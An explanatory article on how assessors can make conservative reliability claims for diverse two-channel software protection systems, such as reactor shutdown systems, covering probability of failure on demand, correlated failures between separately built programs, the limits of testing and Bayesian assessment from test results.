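# Conservative reliability claims for diverse two-channel software systems

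## A two-channel protection system and the claim made for it

A protection system monitors a hazardous plant or machine and brings it to a safe state when something goes wrong. In a nuclear reactor, this usually means shutting the reactor down, which is called a trip. Designers often use two separate subsystems, or channels, and connect them so that either can trip the plant alone. Such a 1-out-of-2 system fails only when both channels fail on the same occasion.

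Where the channels run on software, two teams may build them differently, in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes. This probably helps, but how much it helps any one system is harder to say, because that depends on how often the two channels fail together, which nobody knows in advance. Since the 1990s Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Popov, Peter Bishop and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, have studied what reliability an assessor can still claim for such a system. The assessor judges, for the operator or the regulator, whether the system is reliable enough to use.

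The example used from here on is a reactor shutdown system modelled on the one used throughout *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002). Program A reads pressures from the plant's sensors and program B reads temperatures. Each can send a shutdown signal, and the actuators shut the reactor down if either signal arrives. (The British nuclear plant Sizewell B has a similar system, though its second channel does not depend on software.) Nothing else of importance sits between the channels and the actuators. Littlewood and Rushby insist on this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2011), because a shared voting unit, for example, could fail in a way that no statement about A and B covers.

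### Demands and the probability of failure

A demand is an event that requires the system to act, together with all the input values and conditions that come with it. Two losses of coolant that unfold at different speeds are therefore different demands. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, represent each demand as a point in a very large space. Each point stands for the whole sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors deliver as the event develops. Some demands will occur far more often than others during the plant's life, and the operational profile is the probability distribution over them.

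Software faults are deterministic, so a program that fails on a certain demand will fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault. Its failures are still uncertain in operation because nobody can predict which demand the plant will produce next. Each program has a fixed set of demands that it mishandles, and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the probability that the next demand falls in that set. Suppose program A mishandles every demand in which pressure drops while a particular valve is closed, and one demand in 2,000 is of this sort. The fault then contributes 1/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, to the pfd of channel A. The pfd depends on the operational profile as well as the program, so the same fault would contribute nothing in a plant where that valve never closes.

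Write pA and pB for the pfds of the two channels and pAB for the pfd of the system, which is the probability of a demand that both programs mishandle. Four things can happen on a demand:

| Channel A | Channel B | Reactor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts | acts | shuts down | 1 − pA − pB + pAB |
| fails | acts | shuts down | pA − pAB |
| acts | fails | shuts down | pB − pAB |
| fails | fails | keeps running | pAB |

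Only the last row, a common failure, endangers the plant.

### Why the channels must differ

Engineers have long installed spares to protect against worn or broken parts. An identical spare does little against a design mistake, because it contains the same mistake. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, is a well-known example. It carried two inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's position and motion, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was ready to take over (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996). According to the European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996), the two failed simultaneously, and about 40 seconds into the flight sequence the launcher veered off its path and broke up.

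Running identical copies of software can sometimes protect against its faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely coupled machines and survived 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of those failures occurred only when the operating system was in a particular momentary state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at once. In the terms used here, the two copies did not meet quite the same demand. Identical copies do not give this protection against a fault that depends only on what the reactor is doing.

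Design diversity means building the channels differently so that they do not share design faults. Two teams may work without contact and choose their own methods, or the project may require them to use different programming languages, tools or algorithms. Giving one channel pressure readings and the other temperature readings goes further, since the two programs must then do different calculations. These measures vary how people work and what they produce, but safety depends on whether the programs fail on different demands. Separate teams do not guarantee that, if only because some demands are harder than others for any team to handle.

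### Why a safety case needs a number

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. As Littlewood and Rushby describe the process, analysts first identify the events that must not happen and set a tolerable rate or likelihood for each. They then work down through the design and allocate a reliability requirement to each subsystem, including the shutdown system. If the reactor produces one demand a year on average and the shutdown system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, a demand will go unanswered about once in 10,000 years. With a pfd of 10⁻³, this will happen about once in 1,000 years. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on what follows an unanswered demand, and analysts cannot judge this from the plant analysis without some value for pAB.

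Some licensing regimes instead take an older approach, which sorts systems into classes by their importance to safety and prescribes rules for each class. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, also describes this approach. Its chapter on software reliability applies only where someone has set a numerical target.

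An assessor cannot derive a reliability figure from evidence that a system was developed carefully. Littlewood and Rushby point out that engineers know certain practices improve software, but know little about how much they improve it even on average, and a particular system can be far from the average. There is also good evidence that diversity tends to make systems more reliable, but an assessor cannot use it to determine how reliable a particular system is.

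### Failing to act and acting without need

So far "failure" has meant a failure to trip, but a channel can also trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby call the first a failure of omission and the second a failure of commission. In the 1-out-of-2 arrangement, both channels must fail to act before the system does, but a single channel is enough to cause an unwanted shutdown. If each channel trips the reactor needlessly once in ten years, the pair will do so about once in five years.

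What this costs depends on the plant. An unneeded shutdown may be a nuisance, an expensive loss of output, or a hazard of its own. Littlewood and Rushby put both kinds of failure into one sum, which in simplified form reads

risk per year = d × pAB × c + fA × cA + fB × cB

where d is the number of demands per year, c the cost of an unanswered demand, fA and fB the yearly rates of unwanted trips from each channel, and cA and cB what those trips cost. Demands are rare, and their rarity shrinks the first term only. The second channel is worth having if the reduction in the first term exceeds the last term, which the second channel has added.

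Designers can also make a system that suppresses a warning when it is needed. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 over Europe stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and generated a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer suppressed it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think it plausible that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger the warning.

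The work on two-channel claims deals almost entirely with failures of omission, and pfd refers to these alone.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to explain what an assessor can and cannot learn. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This is uncertainty "in the world" (aleatory), and study cannot remove it. But a real coin may be biased, so the chance of heads is also uncertain. This uncertainty is "about the world" (epistemic), and tossing the coin many times and counting the heads reduces it.

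For the reactor, the uncertainty in the world is whether both programs will mishandle the next demand, and pAB is the probability that they will. The uncertainty about the world is over the value of pAB, which is fixed now that the programs are finished, but unknown. The sentence "I am 95% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴" expresses both kinds of uncertainty, since 10⁻⁴ is a bound on the probability of failure on a demand and 95% is the assessor's confidence in that bound.

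Bayesian inference expresses the second uncertainty as a probability distribution too. The prior is the assessor's distribution over the pfd before the test evidence, and the posterior is the distribution after it. If a test of n demands produces r failures, Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible value x by xʳ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʳ, which is proportional to the chance of that result if x were the true pfd. The products are then rescaled to add up to one.

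Suppose an assessor thinks the system's pfd is either 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, with equal probability. The system then handles 3,000 test demands without a failure.

| Possible pfd | Prior | Chance of 3,000 successes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The worse value is now unlikely but still possible. Averaged over the assessor's beliefs, the probability of failure on the next demand has fallen from 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The calculation assumes that the testers drew the demands from the operational profile, that the tests were independent of one another, and that someone would have noticed any failure.

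The more familiar classical statistics would also give a figure for the whole system, but Littlewood and colleagues prefer Bayesian statistics, partly because of a problem the classical method has with two channels. If channel A passes 100 tests alone and the complete system then passes 50, the classical method gives less confidence in the system than in channel A, although the system can never do worse than channel A. A Bayesian assessor can include that knowledge in the prior.

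### What "conservative" means

The weak point of the calculation is the prior. Nobody believes that a pfd has exactly two possible values, and few assessors could defend any complete distribution in detail. They may be able to defend a partial statement, such as "there is an even chance that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. In conservative Bayesian inference, the method behind much of the later work, the assessor considers all of these priors and reports the most pessimistic result that any of them gives after the tests.

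*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the general solution for statements of this form. Applied to the same 3,000 successful tests, it gives a probability of failure on the next demand of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, somewhat worse than the 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ from the two-value prior. The prior that produces this worst case places half its probability at 10⁻⁴ and the other half at about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. A pfd of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ is high enough to matter and still has a fair chance of passing the tests, whereas 3,000 successes nearly rule out a pfd of 10⁻³, which therefore carries little weight after testing. A prior that looks more pessimistic does not necessarily give a more conservative prediction.

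A conservative bound is a value that a quantity cannot exceed, given only what the assessor has stated or observed. Salako and Muhammad write that this conservatism is relative, since the worst prior changes with the evidence, the beliefs that the assessor can justify, the statistical model and the claim. A bound based on an unjustified "even chance" is therefore unjustified too. A wrong model can also mislead the assessor. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined a nuclear protection system and allowed for doubt about whether successive test results were independent. Their analysis suggests that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because if the results are dependent, software with an undesirably large pfd may still be very likely to pass a long test without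 failing.

### The question about one pair

Suppose the assessor knows for certain that each channel of the reactor system has a pfd of 10⁻³. The value of pAB could still be anything from zero, if the two programs never fail on the same demand, to 10⁻³, if B fails on every demand on which A fails. Multiplying the two pfds gives 10⁻⁶, but pAB equals pA times pB only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and colleagues call the assumption of independent failures completely unrealistic.

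Testing the pair as a single unit avoids the problem, but the number of demands needed rises quickly as the target becomes stricter. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a pfd no worse than 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000. A record from the plant would come too late, because the operator needs the answer before relying on the system. The assessor does have other evidence: each channel's test record, how the teams built the channels, and the knowledge that either channel alone can protect the plant. The assessor has to decide what this evidence supports claiming about these two particular channels.

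## Why two channel figures do not give a system figure: the 1980s and 1990s

The range from zero to 10⁻³ for two channels with pfds of 10⁻³ is one case of a general rule. Every common failure is also a failure of A and a failure of B, so pAB cannot exceed the smaller of pA and pB. There is a lower limit as well. The probability that at least one channel fails is pA + pB − pAB, and this cannot exceed 1. Since pAB cannot be negative either,

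max(0, pA + pB − 1) ≤ pAB ≤ min(pA, pB)

For channels good enough to protect a reactor, pA + pB is far below 1 and the lower limit is zero.

### A million demands

Suppose the plant can produce a million different demands, all equally likely, and each program mishandles 1,000 of them. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³, but the number of demands that both mishandle can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

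| Demands that both programs mishandle | pAB | Relation between the channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never fail together |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | independent |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | fail together 10 times as often as if independent |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | fail together 100 times as often as if independent |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | always fail together |

Independence corresponds to only one of the 1,001 possible overlaps, and these need not be equally likely. If each program's 1,000 bad demands were scattered at random, the overlap would average one demand and exceed three only about 2% of the time. But the bad demands come from mistakes that people made while solving the same problem, and there is no reason to expect them to be random.

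Both ends of the range have occurred in real programs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each ran on the same million random tests. Program 7 failed on 71 tests. Program 12 failed on 427, including all 71 of those. Program 22 was much less reliable, with 9,656 failures, yet it shared none with program 7. On these tests, then, program 7 would have gained nothing from the better partner and everything from the worse one. (Independence would predict 0.03 shared failures with program 12 and 0.7 with program 22, so only the 71 is surprising.)

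The lowest upper bound that an assessor can justify from the channel figures alone is therefore the pfd of the better channel. If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the claim for the system is 10⁻³. Channel B may respond correctly to nearly all the demands on which A fails, but the claim does not take this into account, and reducing B's pfd to 2 × 10⁻³ would not change it.

### The experiment that tested independence

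Early advocates of building several versions of a program expected large gains because they assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran an experiment to test this assumption. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Because the programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to the problem they had used, but their result was enough to show that independence could not be taken for granted.

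The result also held when AI coding agents wrote the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. The 48 programs that passed an acceptance test produced 429 coincident failures in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

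Knight and Leveson also examined the mistakes that caused the failures. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. Another mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, occurred in four programs and caused between 71 and 206 failures in each. It made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times, so counting shared mistakes is a poor substitute for counting shared failures.

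### Independence plus a covariance

The gap between pAB and pA × pB has an exact expression. Let θA(x) be the probability that channel A fails on demand x, and θB(x) the same for channel B. Their averages over the operational profile are pA and pB. Assume the channels fail independently given the demand, meaning that for any particular x, the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Both then fail on x with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and pAB is the average of this product over the operational profile.

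To find that average, write θA(x) as pA + a(x), where a(x) is how far demand x lies above or below A's average, and write θB(x) as pB + b(x). Multiplying out gives

θA(x) × θB(x) = pA × pB + pA × b(x) + pB × a(x) + a(x) × b(x)

Over all demands a(x) and b(x) each average zero, so the two middle terms disappear:

pAB = pA × pB + average of a(x) × b(x)

The last term is the covariance of the two failure probabilities across demands. It is positive if the channels tend to be weak on the same demands and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak.

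In the million-demand example, the covariance is −10⁻⁶ when the programs never fail together and 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ when they always do. Compared with independence, the best case lowers pAB by 10⁻⁶, and the worst case raises it by almost a thousand times as much.

For two finished programs whose faults are deterministic, θA(x) and θB(x) can only be 0 or 1. Independence given the demand then holds automatically, because the demand determines whether each program fails, and the covariance is another way of expressing the overlap between the demands on which each fails. The assumption matters when the outcome is still uncertain given the demand, as with physical parts that may or may not break and programs not yet written.

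### Demands that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the first influential model of programs not yet written. They treated development as a random draw from all the programs a team might produce. The "difficulty" of demand x, θ(x), is the chance that the resulting program fails on it. If two teams work in complete isolation but in the same way, θA and θB are the same function, and their covariance is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every demand is equally difficult.

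Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a toy plant that has five possible demands. Demand 1 has probability 0.99 and no program mishandles it. Demands 2 to 5 have probabilities 0.001, 0.004, 0.0045 and 0.0005. Merging two of their programs that behave alike leaves three that a team might write:

| Program | Chance that a team writes it | Demands it mishandles | pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.1 | 2 and 4 | 0.0055 |
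| II | 0.6 | 3 and 4 | 0.0085 |
| III | 0.3 | 5 | 0.0005 |

The average pfd of one program is 0.0058. Squaring this gives 0.000034, but pairs written by two isolated teams have an average pfd of 0.0037, about 110 times higher. This is because 70% of all programs fail on demand 4 and 60% fail on demand 3. When one program fails, it has probably received one of these demands, so the chance that the other program fails too rises from 0.6% to 64%.

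The teams in this model work in isolation, so their programs fail independently on any given demand, but some demands may still be harder than others.

### Making the builders find different things hard

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to forced diversity, in which teams must use different methods. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, restate the main result, that each method has its own difficulty function and the covariance between the two functions may be negative. When it is negative, the two versions in an average pair are less likely to fail together than if they failed independently.

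Suppose that half of all demands are fast losses of coolant and half are slow ones. Programs built by method A fail on a fast loss with probability 0.0002 and on a slow one with probability 0.0018. For method B, these probabilities are reversed. Either method gives an average pfd of 10⁻³. Two programs built by the same method have an average pAB of 1.64 × 10⁻⁶, while two built by different methods have an average of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. Assuming independence would give 10⁻⁶, which lies between the two.

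Negative covariance is hard to demonstrate outside an invented example. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from another experiment, in which the researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation also took 13 programs built by one method and 29 by the other, and no real project will have that many. If the unusual method produces much poorer programs, they may also fail so often that a mixed pair is less reliable than two programs built by the better method.

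The reactor's pressure and temperature channels are also a case of forced diversity. Engineers usually choose different measurements so that the same physical event will not disable both sets of sensors. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this reason does not apply to design faults in the two programs, so a claim that such faults rarely coincide needs separate evidence.

### Physical causes and shared influences

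R. P. Hughes had applied the same reasoning to hardware in 1987. In his model, as Littlewood and colleagues describe it, the stress on redundant components varies with operating conditions, but the components fail independently under any given condition. Suppose that two relays each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ in normal conditions and 10⁻² in extreme heat, and that one demand in ten comes in extreme heat. Each relay has an overall pfd of about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the product of the two is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The actual probability that both fail is about 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from demands in extreme heat. Heat makes both relays more likely to fail, just as a hard demand makes both programmers more likely to make a mistake.

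The description of a demand must therefore include every condition that affects both channels, or independence given the demand will fail. With software still to be written, it can fail for another reason, which is that the teams are rarely isolated. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, studied influences that reach both teams, such as a clarification of the specification or a shared set of test cases. If nobody knows how such an influence turned out, the probability that both programs fail on demand x becomes

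θAB(x) = θA(x) × θB(x) + covariance over the possible influences

and the average of this extra term over all demands adds to the covariance already described. It may be positive, for example if a misleading clarification made the same demand harder for both teams. It may also be negative, and a manager might try to bring this about by requiring the teams to choose different algorithms. Nor is contact between the teams always harmful on balance, because correcting an error in the specification may improve both programs by more than it increases their tendency to fail together.

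### From the average pair to the pair in the plant

All these results about unwritten programs are averages over the pairs that the teams might have produced. The regulator has to license one pair. In the toy plant, the pairs behind the average pfd of 0.0037 are these:

| Pair of programs | Chance | pAB |
|---|---|---|
| III with I or II | 0.42 | 0 |
| II with II | 0.36 | 0.0085 |
| I with II | 0.12 | 0.0045 |
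| III with III | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| I with I | 0.01 | 0.0055 |

No pair has a pfd of 0.0037. The most common outcome is a system that never fails, followed by one whose second channel adds nothing. If the plant needs a pfd of 0.001 or better, 51% of pairs meet the target, compared with 30% of single programs. Choosing diversity was sensible, but an assessor who knows only how the teams worked cannot tell whether their system is one of the good pairs.

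The programs written by coding agents show a similar spread. Ron and colleagues combined them in every possible group of three and took a majority vote on each test. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But 11,844 of the 17,296 groups had no failures at all, which means that the others averaged about 416, more than the average single program. (Two programs with a common fault can outvote a third that is right, which cannot happen in a 1-out-of-2 system.)

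Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, considered a specific pair of programs rather than a randomly chosen one. An average over possible pairs helps a manager decide, before commissioning the programs, whether to pay for a second team. By the time of licensing, the programs exist, and only the overlap between their own failures matters.

Knowing more about how the programs were developed would not easily give a system figure. *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 2001) models development as a list of possible mistakes, each with a probability of being in a finished program. If no mistake has a probability above one in ten, the average pair has at most a tenth of the average program's probability of failure on demand. This is a clear argument for diversity, but the two programs in a particular plant may still share a mistake,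 and the probabilities cannot be measured in practice. To calculate how likely a given pair is to meet its target, Popov and Strigini also had to assume that mistakes occur independently and that each affects a separate set of demands. They call these assumptions obviously false, but argue that the main results do not depend much on them.

For the specific pair, the identity pAB = pA × pB + covariance still holds, but computing the covariance directly would require a list of every demand that each program mishandles, and pAB could be read from that same list. Testers can realistically learn only coarser information, such as how often each program fails in each of several operating regimes. Popov, Strigini and others later derived bounds from this kind of information. Even if two programs failed independently within every regime, they could still fail together more often than pA × pB overall,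 because some regimes may be harder than others for both.

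## Learning from tests of both channels together, 1991 to 2013

Testers can look for the overlap directly by giving every test demand to both channels. The simplest way to use the results is black-box assessment, which records only whether the system as a whole shut the reactor down.

If the system's pfd is q, the chance that it handles n independent demands without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is below q, testers need enough demands that a system with a pfd of exactly q would pass only one time in a hundred:

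(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 4.6 / q

The last column of this table assumes that each simulated demand takes one minute to run.

| Bound on the pfd | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 46,000 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 460,000 | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 4.6 million | 9 years |

A Bayesian assessor gets almost the same numbers from a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes, the probability that the pfd is above q is (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹, so a bound of 10⁻³ takes 4,602 demands instead of 4,603.

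Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test of this kind on the software-based primary protection system of a nuclear reactor. The target was a pfd of 10⁻³, which was modest because a simple secondary system without software backed up the primary one. The operator's simulator generated each demand by choosing a type of event, such as a pipe break, and then details such as the size and location of the break. The system had to handle 5,000 demands without a failure. The licensing decision was based on qualitative arguments, and the operator volunteered the test as separate evidence.

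### Targets beyond the reach of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) worked out what the same approach would require for aircraft. They considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

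Repairing faults as testers find them does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, plotted how the failure rates of six experimental programs fell with each repair and extrapolated the curves. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 faults before the curve reached the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time increased nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

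A reactor protection system is an easier case than an aircraft. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, and each is an opportunity to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system instead received one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would fall to 16 days. With one demand a year, a shutdown system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ fails about once in 90 million hours, and 46,000 simulated demands are enough to support that claim. Each further tenfold reduction in the pfd still requires ten times as many tests.

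Stricter claims would be easy to support if programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote on every output, each wrong on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, at least two are wrong on about 3 executions in 10¹², which at one execution a second gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². To show that the system meets a target of 10⁻⁹, the assessor would have to show that every pair of programs fails together with a probability below 10⁻⁹, which takes as much testing as testing the whole system against the target. A 1-out-of-2 system has only one pair, and its probability of failing together is pAB, the figure the assessor is trying to establish.

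Littlewood and Strigini come to the same conclusion about measuring the dependence between versions. They also consider using evidence from earlier projects. Suppose a development method has produced versions with low dependence in all ten of its previous uses. If the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will do so again is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves an 8% chance that the new pair will not have low dependence, even if the new project resembles the old ones.

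A prior can contain stronger beliefs, but then the conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini find that if a system has run for a time t without failing, an assessor with no prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running for another t without failing. If the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, the assessor must essentially believe before the test begins that the system meets the requirement.

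Some priors contain a strong assumption that is easy to miss. *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*, by Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone, discusses an earlier proposal for single components that gave only a 1% prior probability to a pfd below 10⁻⁴. Although this prior looks sceptical, it reduced the number of failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence from about 46,050 to 6,831. It spread the remaining 99% evenly between 10⁻⁴ and 1, so nearly all of it lay on pfds high enough for a few hundred tests to rule out. The prior density was about a hundred times lower just above 10⁻⁴, where good and bad components are hard to tell apart by testing, than just below it. An earlier evaluation by Kristiansen had found that more realistic priors required many more tests.

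### When the test ends in a failure

A safety regulator will not normally accept software with a known fault, so a failure stops the test until someone repairs the program. The regulator in Littlewood and Wright's example proposed treating the repaired program as new and giving it the same test again. He considered this conservative because it gave no credit for the successes before the failure.

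It also ignores the failure. Failing on the second demand is a reason to suspect poor workmanship, and a program will eventually pass by luck if it is tested often enough. A program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ would pass one attempt in a hundred even without repairs.

Littlewood and Wright instead include the failure in the next calculation. With a uniform prior and one failure, the assessor needs 6,635 demands in total to be 99% confident of a pfd below 10⁻³, wherever in the sequence the failure occurred. The second test therefore runs for 6,635 demands minus those already used, which makes it longer than the first test if the failure came early and shorter if it came late.

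They prefer a requirement on the chance of failure in future use. A 99% bound of 10⁻³ leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is higher, with no limit on how much higher. If that 1% lay at a pfd of 0.5, it alone would give the next demand a failure probability of 0.005, five times the bound. With a uniform prior, the chance of surviving the next m demands after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 successes, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over the next 46 demands and 17.8% over the next 1,000.

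The table compares the second test under two requirements that both start with a first test of 4,602 demands.

| First failure occurs on demand | Second test, for 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ | Second test, for at most a 17.8% chance of failure in the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

Under the prediction requirement, the second test is always longer than the first. Littlewood and Wright consider this appropriately conservative, since a failed test ought to count against the system. They give no credit for the repair, because the removed fault may have contributed very little to the pfd. But they also assume that the repair did no harm, although a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount. They write that this possibility does not seem easy to model, and they leave it aside.

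### Recording what each channel does

Suppose two shutdown systems each handle 10,000 test demands. In the first, neither channel fails. In the second, channel B fails five times, and channel A shuts the reactor down each time. A black-box assessor, who counts only failures of the whole system, reaches the same conclusion about both and so ignores the evidence that A can work on demands where B fails.

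Littlewood, Popov and Strigini set out clear-box assessment in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000) and developed it further in a 2002 paper. Testers record what both channels do on every demand, though later work also deals with channels tested separately. In n demands, both channels fail together r₁ times, only A fails r₂ times and only B fails r₃ times.

If the demands are independent, the chance of a particular set of counts follows the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Apart from a constant that makes no difference to the inference, this likelihood is

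pAB^r₁ × (pA − pAB)^r₂ × (pB − pAB)^r₃ × (1 − pA − pB + pAB)^(n − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

The 2002 paper swaps pA − pAB and pB − pAB by mistake. The four outcome probabilities sum to one, leaving three unknowns, so the assessor needs a joint prior over pA, pB and pAB. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the joint posterior. The assessor then integrates over pA and pB to find the posterior for pAB. To get the black-box answer from the same beliefs, the assessor integrates the joint prior over pA and pB before the test, then updates the resulting prior for pAB using only the number of common failures.

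The joint prior is hard to write down. It must give zero probability to impossible combinations, such as a pAB greater than pA, and it must express how beliefs about the three values depend on one another. For instance, an assessor would have to say how much their opinion of pAB would change if they learned that channel A was ten times worse than expected. Few engineers could answer that with a number, and the calculation then involves integrals that a computer has to approximate. Littlewood and colleagues therefore looked for simpler priors.

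### The convenient prior that ignores the channels

Statisticians often choose a prior from a family that keeps its form when updated with data, because the update then requires only addition. For four outcomes this is the Dirichlet family. A Dirichlet prior has one positive parameter for each outcome, a₁ to a₄, and these behave rather like counts from earlier imaginary tests. After the real tests, the assessor adds each outcome's observed count to its parameter.

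Littlewood and colleagues report that with this prior, clear-box and black-box assessment always give the same posterior for the system. The reason is visible in the parameters. Under a Dirichlet distribution, the probability of a single outcome follows a beta distribution, which has two parameters: one for that outcome and one for all the others added together. For pAB after the tests, these are

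a₁ + r₁ and (a₂ + a₃ + a₄) + (n − r₁)

Of the test results, only the number of common failures and the total number of demands affect the expected value of pAB; the counts r₂ and r₃ do not. If all four prior parameters are 1 and 10,000 demands produce no common failure, the expected value is 1/10,004, whether A failed on none of those demands or on 500 of them.

The mathematics is correct for someone who really holds these beliefs, but the beliefs are odd. Under a Dirichlet prior, the assessor learns nothing about pAB from how the other three outcomes divide up. Someone who thinks that two weak channels are more likely to fail together cannot accept that. An assessor who chooses the prior to make the calculation easy therefore excludes the individual channels' records as evidence about pAB before seeing them.

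### Ten thousand demands with known channels

Another way to simplify the prior is to treat the channels' pfds as known, so that only pAB is uncertain. The pfds are roughly known if both channels are ready-made products with very long operating records in similar use.

Littlewood and colleagues take pA as 0.001 and pB as 0.0005, so pAB lies between 0 and 0.0005. Their first prior is uniform over this range. Its mean of 0.00025 is quite pessimistic, because it implies that A will fail on about half of the demands on which B fails. They then suppose that 10,000 test demands produce ten failures of A and five of B, the numbers expected from the known pfds, and vary how many of these failures are common to both. The table gives the median and the 99th percentile of the posterior for pAB. The assessor is 99% sure that pAB does not exceed the 99th percentile.

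| Common failures | Black-box median | Clear-box median | Black-box 99th percentile | Clear-box 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 | 0.00041 | 0.000245 |
| 1 | 0.000155 | 0.00012 | 0.000465 | 0.00033 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.000283 | 0.000485 | 0.000448 |
| 5 | 0.000375 | 0.00044 | 0.000488 | 0.000489 |

In the top row, taking the channel failures into account lowers the 99% bound by about 40%. The reduction is smaller with a prior that concentrates around 0.00025, where the bound falls only from 0.000343 to 0.0003. In the bottom row, A failed on every demand on which B failed. The clear-box assessor sees this, but the black-box assessor sees only five system failures in 10,000 demands, so the black-box median is too optimistic, at 0.000375 instead of 0.00044.

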